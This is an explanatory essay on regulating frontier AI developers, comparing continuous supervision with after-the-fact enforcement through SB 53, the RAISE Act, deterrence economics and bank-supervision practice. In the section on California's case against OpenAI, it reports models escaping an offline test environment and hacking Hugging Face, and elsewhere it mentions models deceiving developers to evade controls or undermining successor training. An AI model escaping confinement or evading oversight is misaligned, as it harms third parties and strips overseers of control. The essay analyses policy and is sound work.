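# Supervision and Enforcement as Ways of Regulating Frontier AI Developers

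## What supervision and enforcement are

Governments have two main ways of holding a company to public rules about risk. Under supervision, officials monitor the company continuously, read its private records and press it to fix problems as they find them. Under enforcement, officials set rules, watch for violations, investigate them and seek penalties. Governments supervise banks and nuclear plants closely but regulate many other businesses mainly through enforcement. Legislators and researchers disagree about which method suits frontier AI developers, the few companies that train the most capable AI models. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on these companies that use elements of both methods. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws.

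### A weak safeguard, before and after release

Suppose a developer plans to release a new model in three weeks. The model refuses to help anyone build a biological weapon, but the company's safety team has found in testing that a determined user can get round the refusals fairly easily. The team writes this up in an internal memo. The product team wants to keep the release date, and nobody outside the company knows about any of this.

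A supervisor with staff assigned to the company could learn of the memo that week, from the company's regular reports or by asking for the latest test results. The officials read it, question the people who wrote it, and ask managers why they think the model is ready. If the answers are poor, they send a supervisory finding, which is a notice, usually confidential, that the company must correct a weakness, whether or not it has broken a rule. They could also delay the launch if they had the powers that Wills describes in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*. If this works, the company repairs the safeguards and releases the model late, and the public probably never hears why.

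An enforcement agency can do little in those three weeks, because it doesn't know about the memo and a weak safeguard may not break any law. California's frontier AI statute, SB 53, in force since January 2026, shows how a breach could occur later. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it, and bars the developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. Suppose the company promised stronger safeguards in its framework before any release, but released the model on schedule anyway with a report describing the safeguards as sound. The state would then have a case, which the Attorney General might learn of from an employee or after someone has misused the model. Investigators would obtain the memo, which matters because SB 53 excuses a statement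 that was reasonable and made in good faith. By the time the state sues, the model may have been in use for months. The civil penalty is up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

### Four differences

| | Supervision | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| When officials act | Continuously, often before any harm | After a suspected breach |
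| What they may see | Non-public records, staff and meetings, as a matter of routine | Whatever an investigation of the suspected breach can obtain |
| What triggers action | A weakness, or only a worry | Evidence that someone broke a rule |
| What they can impose | Advice, findings, required changes, sometimes a delay | Fines, orders and court judgments |

Supervision and enforcement differ mainly in how regulators get information and how much discretion they have. Both supervisors and enforcement agencies can compel a company to hand over documents, but an enforcement agency normally needs a suspicion first, while a supervisor does not. A supervisor can also act on what it finds even when no rule covers it. Daniel Tarullo, a Harvard law professor and former governor of the Federal Reserve, writes in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* that American bank supervisors routinely identify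 unsafe practices that no statute or regulation addresses. Most of what they tell a bank to do is not legally binding, but the bank usually does it.

Tarullo's explanation for why banking needs such an odd arrangement applies fairly well to AI. An environmental agency can measure what comes out of a chimney and compare it with a limit. Nobody can measure a bank's risk of failure directly, so regulators set limits on things they can observe, such as how much shareholders' capital the bank has. A bank can meet all of those limits while its risk of failure rises, so someone with access to its books has to watch for that. The chance that an AI model will contribute to a catastrophe is at least as hard to observe. A developer can comply with a rule requiring tests and a published framework even if its tests miss the danger.

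Banks obey supervisors' instructions that have no legal force largely because supervisors have always had some power to punish them. American states began supervising banks in the early 1800s, and the federal government followed with the National Banking Act of 1863, under which the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency chartered national banks and sent examiners to inspect them. These banks issued notes that circulated as money, and had to deposit government bonds with the Treasury to back them. If a bank broke the Act's requirements, the Comptroller could effectively close it by putting it into receivership. The Comptroller often held back, because closing a bank also cut off local credit, which was too drastic a response to a modest breach. Examiners instead used the threat of closure to demand changes in imprudent practices that the Act didn't forbid. Tarullo, drawing on a 2025 history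 by Peter Conti-Brown and Sean Vanatta, points out that this leverage was fragile, because if a bank ignored the advice, the Comptroller could take legal action only if the bank was also violating the statute. Congress later gave the federal agencies less drastic powers, adding cease-and-desist orders and the removal of bank officials in 1966, and fines in 1978. Tarullo concedes that the line between supervision and enforcement was never sharp.

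### Licences, lawsuits and self-regulation

Three other arrangements sit close to these two. A licensing regime puts a gate in front of an activity, as when a drug company must win approval before selling a medicine. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, considered licences for releasing frontier models, and perhaps for training them, but thought them warranted only for the riskiest activities. A licence settles whether a company may start; supervision carries on afterwards. Governments often join them, though, and Wills would do so too: his scheme would forbid a company to train a model above some amount of computing unless it submitted to supervision. (One term in this literature can mislead. The "supervisory authority" that Anderljung and colleagues describe penalises non-compliance after the fact, which a bank regulator would call enforcement.)

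Private liability doesn't need a regulator. People who suffer harm sue the company, and a court may award them damages. California kept this route narrow in SB 53. Employees who suffer retaliation for raising safety concerns can sue, but members of the public can't sue a developer merely for failing to comply with the Act. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes letting developers opt in to certification by private bodies that the government authorises and oversees. In return, developers would gain protection from tort suits (claims for damages over harm) when customers misuse their models.

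Under voluntary self-regulation, companies write their own safety rules and check their own compliance. Several frontier developers were already doing this before any statute required it. California's legislators acknowledged this in SB 53's opening findings, criticized the reporting as uneven, and made the practice mandatory. Developers still write most of the content of their rules, but the state can punish them for departing from what they wrote. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, similarly describes an arrangement in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies get some power to check.

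Real agencies mix these methods. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to register with a new state office called DIGIT, report critical safety incidents to it within 72 hours, send it quarterly assessments of catastrophic risk, and pay fees, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. These duties resemble supervision, and DIGIT sits inside the state's Department of Financial Services. But DIGIT will also enforce parts of the Act alongside the Attorney General, as the law firm Davis Polk notes. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) reports that the Attorney General announced a dedicated AI unit in November 2026 to lead her office's share of the work. She can sue over missing reports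 and false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Governor Hochul's announcement, *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. New York has therefore adopted much of the information-gathering part of supervision, but these duties show much less sign of the discretion to make a company change course over a weakness that breaks no rule. The European Union's AI Act also mixes the two methods, with steps that run from a request for information up to a fine.

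### Who the frontier developers are

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model trained on broad data, whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It has the heavier duties of publishing a framework and regularly summarizing the risk from using its models inside the company. New York uses the same two thresholds, as Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* explains.

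Both thresholds are proxies for danger. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could pose severe risks to public safety, but acknowledged that this definition was too loose for regulators to apply. They suggested using a very large amount of computing as a first test to identify likely frontier models. California's legislators also expect their threshold to become outdated, so from 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change it.

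Few companies qualify, mainly because a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the number of American firms producing them at five to ten. A LessWrong essay, *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, counts three to six at the very front. The small number matters when choosing how to regulate, because close supervision takes many people. In 2014, according to the same essay, the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff working exclusively on each of the eight most important bank holding companies. At that rate, ten AI developers would need 150 to 200 supervisors, which a government could manage, but a thousand developers would be much harder to supervise this way.

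### Regulating the company instead of the model

A legislature also has to decide what to regulate. It could regulate particular models, or particular uses of AI such as hiring and lending. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for regulating the company itself, which they call entity-based regulation. The rules would apply to firms above some threshold of size or spending, and would cover anything those firms do that creates serious risk.

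Ball and Ramakrishnan's case against model-based laws begins with the computing threshold. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill built around a threshold of 10^26 operations. That same month, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Its performance improved with the computing it used while answering, which a threshold on training doesn't capture. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill would almost certainly not have covered it. Operations are also awkward to count, because it can be unclear whether the total includes computing used to generate artificial training data or computing used in a training run that failed and had to start again. SB 53 settles the status of fine-tuning, but its definition doesn't explicitly cover artificial data or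 failed runs.

Dangerous abilities could trigger regulation directly, without a proxy. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that this would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities, because they could avoid regulation by not finding any.

The better part of Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument, though, concerns risks that inspecting a single model would not reveal. A company might guard a powerful training technique so badly that a foreign government steals it. An employee might sabotage the systems that monitor safety, or managers might quietly abolish an internal committee that was supposed to restrain them. Two models that are each tolerable alone might be dangerous together. They compare AI companies with banks, where a lapse in the firm's processes can make a safe product risky overnight, and contrast both with drug makers, whose pills mostly stay as safe as they were when they left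 the factory. The contrast is a little too neat, since Wills counts drug safety among the fields where supervision is well established. Still, a developer can keep changing a model after release and can use it internally before anyone outside has seen it, so in this respect AI companies seem more like banks than drug makers.

Their illustrative trigger is spending more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or planning to in the current one. A company could try to avoid the trigger by splitting its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and bank regulators have long experience of looking through such structures, and this would be easy to spot with so few firms at the frontier.

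The other, harder problem is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well below any spending threshold. Anderljung and colleagues record that when Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model in 2023, users posted the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, on public websites within about a week. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that the leading firms would still create risks and need watching, which seems right, but they admit they have no very good answer for everyone behind the frontier. Entity-based regulation is therefore a plan only for the leading firms.

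It also leaves the choice between supervision and enforcement open. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on what a covered company should have to do, and the possibilities they list range from simple disclosure to the constant inspection of nuclear plants. SB 53 is close to a compromise they had called sensible. Computing power helps determine which companies are covered, and many of the duties then apply across the company, including to its cybersecurity, governance and internal use of models.

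### What a government still has to decide

A government that accepts all this must still decide how much to rely on each method. Relying more on supervision lets officials catch weak safeguards before release, but it also gives them wide discretion behind closed doors. Enforcement comes later, but relying on it more gives companies clearer rules and a public hearing.

Another question is whether one agency should oversee both stability and conduct. Stability means preventing failures that would harm society at large, such as a model helping someone make a weapon. Conduct is how a company treats its customers and others it deals with. State attorneys general already work on conduct. Many states have sued AI companies over harmful chatbot conversations, mostly under general consumer protection laws, according to The Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement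 Activity From States* (2026). It is not at all clear whether the people who bring those suits should also read confidential safety memos.

The remaining difficulty is judging companies with such short records. Nuclear inspectors can use an agreed estimate of how often a reactor core is likely to be damaged, and bank examiners have standard measures of possible losses. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* points out that frontier AI has no agreed measure of whether a model is safe, and the companies have not operated at this scale long enough to show what a normal year looks like.

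## How penalties deter, and where deterrence runs out

An enforcement agency can take only a few companies to court, so most of its effect has to come from companies that obey the law because they expect to be penalised otherwise. Economists usually analyse this with a model by Gary Becker of the University of Chicago. In *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to do better from it than from other uses of their time and resources. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but differ in what they stand to gain and lose. Becker meant the model to cover all kinds of offences, from robbery to tax evasion, but it probably suits companies better than robbers, since companies employ people to calculate gains and losses.

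The simplest version describes a company that cares only about its average profit. Let G be what the company gains by breaking a rule, F the sanction, and p the probability that the authorities detect the breach and punish it. A company that complies gains nothing extra. A company that breaks the rule keeps G in every case and pays F with probability p, so on average it gains G − pF. The penalty deters the breach when that figure is below zero:

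pF > G, or equivalently p > G/F

The product pF is the expected penalty. A government can increase it by raising either p or F, and in this formula doubling one has the same effect as doubling the other. But Becker noted that people with experience of the courts generally believed offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment. Raising p costs more, because it takes investigators, lawyers and judges, whereas a legislature can raise F by changing a number in a statute. Rare but enormous fines therefore seem to be a less expensive way to deter companies, provided that the companies can pay them and believe the government will impose them.

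### A $300 million safeguard

Suppose a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue could gain $300 million by skipping a safeguard, perhaps because it would release a model a few weeks before a rival. The $300 million is hypothetical, but it is only about two days' revenue. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is about eleven minutes' revenue. Even if punishment were certain (p = 1), the company would finish $299 million ahead.

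A fine of 3% of revenue would be $1.5 billion. (The European Union's AI Act also ties its maximum fines to revenue.) The company would then give up the plan if it thought p was above 0.2, a one in five chance. The same arithmetic applies to other sanctions, including an order to hand over the profit from the breach.

| Sanction | Probability of punishment needed to deter |
|---|---|
| $1 million fine | None is high enough |
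| $10 million fine | None is high enough |
| Surrender of the $300 million gain, with no fine | None is high enough (the company breaks even at 1) |
| $1.5 billion fine | Above 0.2 |
| $1.5 billion fine and surrender of the gain | Above 0.17 |

Surrendering the profit deters nobody by itself, because a company that can lose only what it gained risks nothing by trying.

These figures treat the skipped safeguard as one violation. SB 53 sets its limit per violation but doesn't specify how to count violations. If a court counted each day separately, a full year of non-compliance could cost $365 million, which would deter the company if p were above about 0.82. A fined company also usually loses more than the fine. For example, a public finding that it lied about safety could drive away customers and staff. But shareholders pay the fine, and the manager who insisted on the release date may keep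 the bonus.

### What fines did to American paper mills

Fines can work well in practice, at least where officials can see the breaches. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) used federal records from 1988 to 1996 on 217 large pulp, paper and paperboard mills in the United States. Each mill's permit limited two common kinds of water pollution, and the mill had to report its discharges every month. Twenty-three state and federal authorities policed the mills and inspected each one about once a year. The records contain 423 violations but only 24 fines, which averaged $48,000, and 44 formal actions that carried no fine, such as administrative orders and notices of non-compliance.

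Shimshack and Ward estimated how the chance of a violation changed after an authority fined any mill in its area, and whether it changed further for the fined mill. Authorities inspect suspicious mills more often, which can make inspections appear to cause violations. To correct for this, Shimshack and Ward adjusted for how often each mill was usually inspected, and used inspections of other mills in the same area to isolate changes in inspection unrelated to the mill itself.

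Shimshack and Ward found that a fine on one mill cut the probability of violations across the state by about 64% in the following year and about 27% the year after. The fined mill improved hardly more than the other mills in the state. They detected no effect from formal actions without fines. An extra inspection reduced violations much less than an extra fine did, and its effect faded quickly.

The fall is surprisingly large given how small the fines were. Total fines divided by the number of violations come to roughly $2,700 per violation, which is tiny for a large paper mill. Perhaps violating saved the mills very little. Shimshack and Ward also suggest that a fine can bring bad publicity and worse relations with the regulator, and that mills were unsure how strict their regulator was. The p that matters in Becker's condition is the company's own estimate, and a mill that saw its neighbour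 fined had reason to raise that estimate.

The sample is small, with twenty-four fines from only eight of the authorities. Authorities may also tend to fine after a bad spell that would have ended anyway, but that probably doesn't explain most of the fall, because bad spells in the data lasted no more than about three months and the average fine came more than five months after the violation. *When and Why Do Plants Comply?* (Gray and Shadbegian, 2005), a separate study of paper mills in the 1980s, supports the same conclusion for big companies. It found that mills owned by larger firms responded less to inspections than other mills did, and more to other enforcement actions.

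The main reason for caution in applying this to AI is that a paper mill's breach showed up as a number on a monthly form, so the authorities knew about violations and only had to decide whether to punish them. Frontier developers have no comparable number to report.

### SB 53, a law that relies on fines

California's statute is meant to make some of the missing information public. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer's safety framework must cover ten topics, including how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors, secures unreleased models and manages the risks of using models internally. When it releases a new frontier model, the company must publish a report summarizing its assessments of catastrophic risk. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, it must send the state's Office of Emergency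 Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use. All frontier developers, large or not, must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

The Office of Emergency Services reviews the incident reports, and from 2027 it will publish an annual anonymized summary. The Act gives the office no power to inspect a company, order a better safeguard or delay a release. Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation. The penalty clause covers only large developers. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must still report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the Act sets no fine for failing to do either.

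Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exemption, and narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. The $10 million maximum wouldn't have changed the result for the $300 million safeguard unless the court found more than 30 violations.

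A company may not need to risk even the $1 million. SB 53 lets it rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer can therefore drop a safeguard it finds inconvenient. It would have to explain the change publicly, which some companies would dislike, but p would be zero because omitting the safeguard would no longer breach the framework.

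### California's case against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, apparently without using SB 53. The case concerns an attack that July on Hugging Face, another AI company. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI was testing models in an environment that was supposed to be offline, but they broke out, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face. Bonta alleges that this was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes two legal grounds, public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law. None of the press accounts mentions a claim under SB 53, and there seems to have been no reported action under the Act by early December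 2026, eleven months after it took effect.

The older laws may be more useful than SB 53, which offers only a fine when a developer breaks its framework or fails to file a report. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on the incident.

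Whoever wins, the case has some advantages over a confidential supervisory finding. Bonta has had to state in public what he thinks OpenAI did wrong, and OpenAI can contest it before a judge who works for neither side. A supervisor who misunderstood a test result might press a company into a pointless change without anyone outside finding out. If the court rules on whether it is unlawful to test a dangerous model in a leaky environment, every developer that tests such models will learn something about where the line is. (A settlement would teach them much less.)

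A judgment can also influence companies that weren't part of the case, as fines did among the paper mills. That would help if dangerous abilities spread beyond the few companies that a government could supervise closely.

### Broken promises as deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and competition agency, can bring cases about AI safety without an AI statute, because the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. Under the agency's long-standing policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC has often used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies, even where no law required them to promise as much.

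A safety promise could work the same way. Suppose a developer tells customers that outside experts test every model for biological misuse before release, then skips the test to meet a deadline. The FTC could argue that the company misled people who chose its product partly because it seemed careful. The agency would have to show that the promise mattered to buyers, which may be difficult when most of them use the model for routine office work, though a hospital or a bank might well care. A vague statement that the company takes safety seriously would be much harder to prove false.

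This approach is also weak on financial penalties. For a first deception, the FTC usually obtains an order about future conduct, and it can seek civil penalties if the company breaks that order. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 over violations of a 2012 privacy order. In Becker's terms, the penalty F can be close to zero for the first breach and very large for the second. A cautious company can also avoid liability for deception by promising less. SB 53's compulsory frameworks only partly close this gap.

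Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported on 30 September, the day after the companies agreed to voluntary standards at the White House, that the FTC was investigating the dangers their technology poses to consumers. A senior official said the agency planned to demand information and compel testimony from executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and the research group METR, among others. The official also said that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had been worried about the companies before the Hugging Face attack. Ferguson had suggested a week earlier that developers should be liable for harm when they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that lead to hacks. The inquiry covers the whole industry, so it could give officials some of the information a supervisor would have. But it is a single investigation, and what the FTC learns will go out of date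 as the companies train new models.

State officials have used similar arguments. Florida has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they concealed serious risks and suppressed internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). After the Hugging Face attack, a coalition of attorneys general wrote to Altman that OpenAI may have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws (City & State Pennsylvania, 2026).

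### Where deterrence runs out

All of this assumes that the company can pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, pointed out that someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability like a $30,000 one, because $30,000 is all they can lose. In the same way, an electricity company worth $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage and spend too little on its safety.

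The numbers for AI could be much larger. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $5 trillion, the developer responsible is worth $500 billion, and the chance of the catastrophe is 0.3%. A precaution that costs $1 billion would cut the chance to 0.2%. For society the precaution is worth 0.1% of $5 trillion, or $5 billion, so the company ought to take it. But even if the law makes the company pay for any harm it causes, the most it can lose is $500 billion. The precaution saves it 0.1% of that, or $500 million, which is less than the precaution costs, so the company won't take it. Raising the penalty doesn't help, because the company can't pay more than it is worth.

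Shavell found that the problem is smaller under a negligence rule, where a company that took proper care owes nothing even if an accident happens. If the court would accept the $1 billion precaution as proper care, buying it removes the company's whole 0.3% risk of losing $500 billion. Removing that risk is worth $1.5 billion to the company, so it buys the precaution. The result depends on the company knowing in advance what a court will accept, and nobody can say with much confidence what proper care is for frontier AI.

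Compulsory insurance may solve only part of this problem. It would have to be compulsory because companies have little reason to insure against losses they would never have to pay. Shavell's model suggests that it would make companies think harder about whether to start a dangerous activity, but whether they would then take more care depends on what the insurer can check. An insurer can verify that a nuclear plant has installed a safety device, and charge less for it, but can't easily tell how well the plant trains its operators. Much of an AI developer's safety work, such as how hard its staff try to break a model before release, seems similarly hard to check.

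Low detection is probably a more common problem. The $1.5 billion fine worked only if p was above 0.2, and a skipped test leaves no trace outside the company. The authorities learned of the Hugging Face attack in July because OpenAI announced it. According to the Los Angeles Times, Bonta's office says it still doesn't know the full extent of the problem because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions. SB 53's duty to report incidents would be of limited help, because it covers a model that escapes from a test and hacks another company only if someone is hurt, the damage amounts to a catastrophe, or the model deceived its developer to evade controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

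AI companies also have less reason to be honest than the paper mills did. Shimshack and Ward found no sign that the mills falsified their reports, and noted that employees could go to prison for doing so. Under SB 53, the maximum fine for hiding an incident is $1 million, the same as for any other violation. If each disclosure leads to a lawsuit, some companies may decide to disclose less.

Litigation is slow, and AI companies change quickly. Bonta filed his case four months after an incident that OpenAI had itself disclosed, which is fast for a state investigation, but a judgment could still take years. A company cares less about a fine it might pay later. If it discounts future money at a rate of 10% a year, a $1.5 billion fine that arrives after four years is worth about $1 billion when the company makes its decision, and p has to exceed 0.29 instead of 0.2. At 30%, which may be closer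 to the attitude of a company that believes it is in a race, p has to exceed 0.57. A fine based on revenue at the time of judgment would offset some of this if the company had grown. But by then the model at issue will probably be obsolete, and the staff who tested it may have left.

Causation is the hardest thing to prove in many private lawsuits. If someone makes a biological weapon with advice from a chatbot, the victims' lawyers must show that the advice made a difference, even though the attacker may also have used textbooks and two other companies' models. To enforce SB 53, the Attorney General has to prove only that a company departed from its framework or misled the public about it, not that it caused any harm. This advantage of public penalties over private lawsuits depends on the company having written a framework specific enough to violate.

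A fine imposed after a pandemic can't undo the deaths, and a large enough disaster might leave no functioning court to impose one. The paper mills learned how strict their regulators were by watching a series of small breaches and small fines. With catastrophic risk, the first case that developers can learn from may be the disaster the law was supposed to prevent.

Deterrence also works only on choices. Shimshack and Ward could treat a mill's violations as decisions because truly accidental ones were unusual for the pollutants they studied. But a developer may release a dangerous model believing it is safe, because its tests missed the danger. A larger fine might persuade the developer to test more, but it can't persuade the developer to fix a fault that nobody there knows about.

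### When rules should come before harm

Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) offers a way to decide how much these weaknesses matter. Shavell compares private liability with regulation, under which a company must meet a standard whether or not anyone gets hurt. SB 53 counts as regulation in this sense, even though the state enforces it by suing. Shavell argues that the choice depends on whether officials or companies know more about the risk, whether companies could pay for the harm, whether they might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run.

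The best argument for liability is that when a company understands its risks better than officials do, and has to pay for the harm it causes, it can choose sensible precautions without waiting for an official to guess what they are. Developers certainly know more about their models than any agency does. But Ball observes that researchers don't fully understand how these systems work or how to control them, so developers' knowledge is limited too. Ball considers tort liability inadequate during the transition to advanced AI, but also doubts that a traditional regulator could adapt fast enough.

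Whether a developer can pay for the harm it causes depends on the harm. A company with $50 billion in revenue can easily compensate several thousand customers who followed dangerous medical advice, but it can't pay for a pandemic. The chance of escaping a lawsuit also depends on the harm. A family that has a transcript of a harmful conversation knows whom to sue, whereas the victims of a weapon whose makers may have used several models might never find out.

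Shavell (2012) argues that a negligence rule is cheaper to enforce than regulation because courts examine a company's behaviour only when harm has occurred, and so can examine it more closely. This argument is strong when there are thousands of companies and most of them never hurt anyone, but it is weaker for the handful of companies at the frontier, because the staff needed to watch them closely would cost very little compared with the harm the government wants to prevent.

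Shavell's conditions therefore favour lawsuits for most everyday harms from AI and rules set in advance for catastrophic ones. In the working-paper version of *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) similarly concluded that the law should directly constrain activities that seriously endanger health or the environment. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell (1984) found that using both liability and regulation is generally better than relying on either alone. Liability is too weak when companies may escape a suit or be unable to pay, and regulators make mistakes because they lack information.

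When courts are unpredictable, companies have their own reason to want rules in advance. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that when courts make mistakes, the risk of being wrongly held liable discourages useful as well as harmful activity. If the government sets a safety standard beforehand, companies that meet it can face smaller penalties or, in some situations, be fully protected from lawsuits. Ball's proposal to shield certified developers from some tort claims follows similar reasoning.

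With that protection, a company that met a bad standard could release an unsafe model and owe its victims nothing. To write a good standard, officials would need to know which tests find dangerous abilities and which safeguards fail under pressure. The companies have most of that knowledge, and neither SB 53's published summaries nor a lawsuit over a past incident would give officials much of it before the next release.

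## How supervision works inside a developer

Supervision is meant to get that knowledge to officials while they can still use it. Wills describes it as two powers working together, one to gather information and one to decide what to do about it. Officials need both because they can't stop a bad release without the power to give orders, and they would be guessing at what to order if they knew very little. Even gathering information takes discretion, because once officials can ask for more than the standard reports, someone has to decide what to request.

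Because Wills would make supervision a condition of training a large model, officials would be in place before the model existed. They would also have a serious last resort, since a company that refused to show its records could lose its permission to train. (The threat of closure did the same job for the Comptroller's bank examiners in the nineteenth century.)

Supervisors would start by collecting regular reports on each developer's activities, safety measures and test results, and would ask for more information where something looked worrying. In the early years they would mostly spread good safety practices between companies. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. Wills also suggests that supervisors could hold back a new capability until institutions critical to safety have had time to adapt. That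 would give them a lot of power over the industry's timetable, and it seems harder to justify than stopping a release with broken safeguards.

In the full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that governments should supervise an industry only if no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the danger of giving officials so much discretion, and supervision could succeed. For catastrophic risks, the limits of fines and lawsuits support the first condition and the size of the risks supports the second, but it is harder to be confident about the third.

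### Continuous monitoring by dedicated teams

Unlike most regulators, supervisors of large banks and nuclear plants also watch each company all year round, rather than inspecting it occasionally, and assign it dedicated staff who get to know its systems, habits and people.

Supervisors don't need to be based inside the company, although the American nuclear regulator does keep resident inspectors at power plants. Supervisors at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York spent roughly 90% of their hours at the largest banks' offices in the decade before 2014, but about 55% in 2014. The share fell because remote access to the banks' systems had improved and the Fed wanted its staff to be more independent and to share more with each other. Most of an AI developer's records are digital too, so the same arrangement would probably work. But officials should examine model weights on the company's premises,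 because a second copy in a government office could also be stolen.

The cost of supervision seems bearable because there are so few frontier developers and the stakes are so high. How much the public gains from this spending depends on how easily companies can game simpler rules, how hard the companies are to understand from outside, and how fast things can go wrong.

The best reason to watch AI developers continuously is that harm can happen too quickly for an inspection timed to a model's release to prevent it. Developers tend to concentrate their safety tests around the release, but by then the model may have been working on the company's own research for some time. During that period, it could undermine the training of its successor or escape, or a foreign government could steal it.

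Complexity is also a fairly good reason for supervision, since even the developers don't fully understand their models. The risk that companies will game the rules is a slightly weaker reason. A company that knows exactly which test results it must report can train its models to do well on those tests without making them safer, and this is harder if a supervisor can ask for something unexpected. But most profitable industries have a motive to game their regulators, and few are supervised this way. Banks and nuclear plants are, but that doesn't prove that either industry needs it. Nuclear plants may be supervised this way partly because nuclear accidents frighten voters.

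### A year of supervision

*Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) describes how the New York Fed supervised the most important financial companies in its district between about 2014 and 2016. In early 2016 there were twelve, including JP Morgan Chase, Citigroup and Goldman Sachs. Each company had its own supervisory team, led by a senior officer who dealt directly with the chief executive and the board. Team members followed the company's finances, its main lines of business, or its governance and operations. In 2014 the teams averaged 12 people, plus about 9 specialists in particular risks, such as credit or liquidity. A team of the same size supervising an AI developer might include people who can test models, security engineers, and a few people who understand boards and budgets.

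At the start of each year, the team works out which risks matter most at the company and writes a plan for what it will look into, which it doesn't show the company. A committee of senior Fed officials sets the final priorities and discusses them again twice a year. At an AI developer, the plan might put the theft of model weights first, followed by the use of unreleased models in the company's own research. Two discussions a year would probably be too few, because the team would need to revise its plan whenever the developer started a large training run or got a surprising test result.

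Then the team reads. It can demand any report the bank produces, and it receives a steady supply of them, some daily and some quarterly. It takes particular interest in what executives and directors receive, because those papers show what they knew when they made a decision. The equivalents at an AI developer would include:

- evaluation results from each stage of training, including the ones that the company didn't publish
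- logs of what models wrote and did, with customers' identities removed
- records of security incidents and of who can reach the weights
- a list of the staff and AI agents using each unreleased model, and what they are allowed to do with it
- the papers that went to the board before a release.

A sensible rule is for supervisors to ask for whatever information the company's own safety team relies on, or should rely on. They would seldom need the training algorithms, which are commercially very sensitive.

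About twenty officials can't read everything that thousands of employees write. The New York Fed's teams had the same problem, and dealt with it mainly by looking for changes from one report to the next. They also depended on summaries prepared by the banks they supervised. A company can leave awkward things out of a summary, but doing so is risky because supervisors who suspect that it is hiding something can examine it much more closely. Supervisors can still miss what employees say to each other in private.

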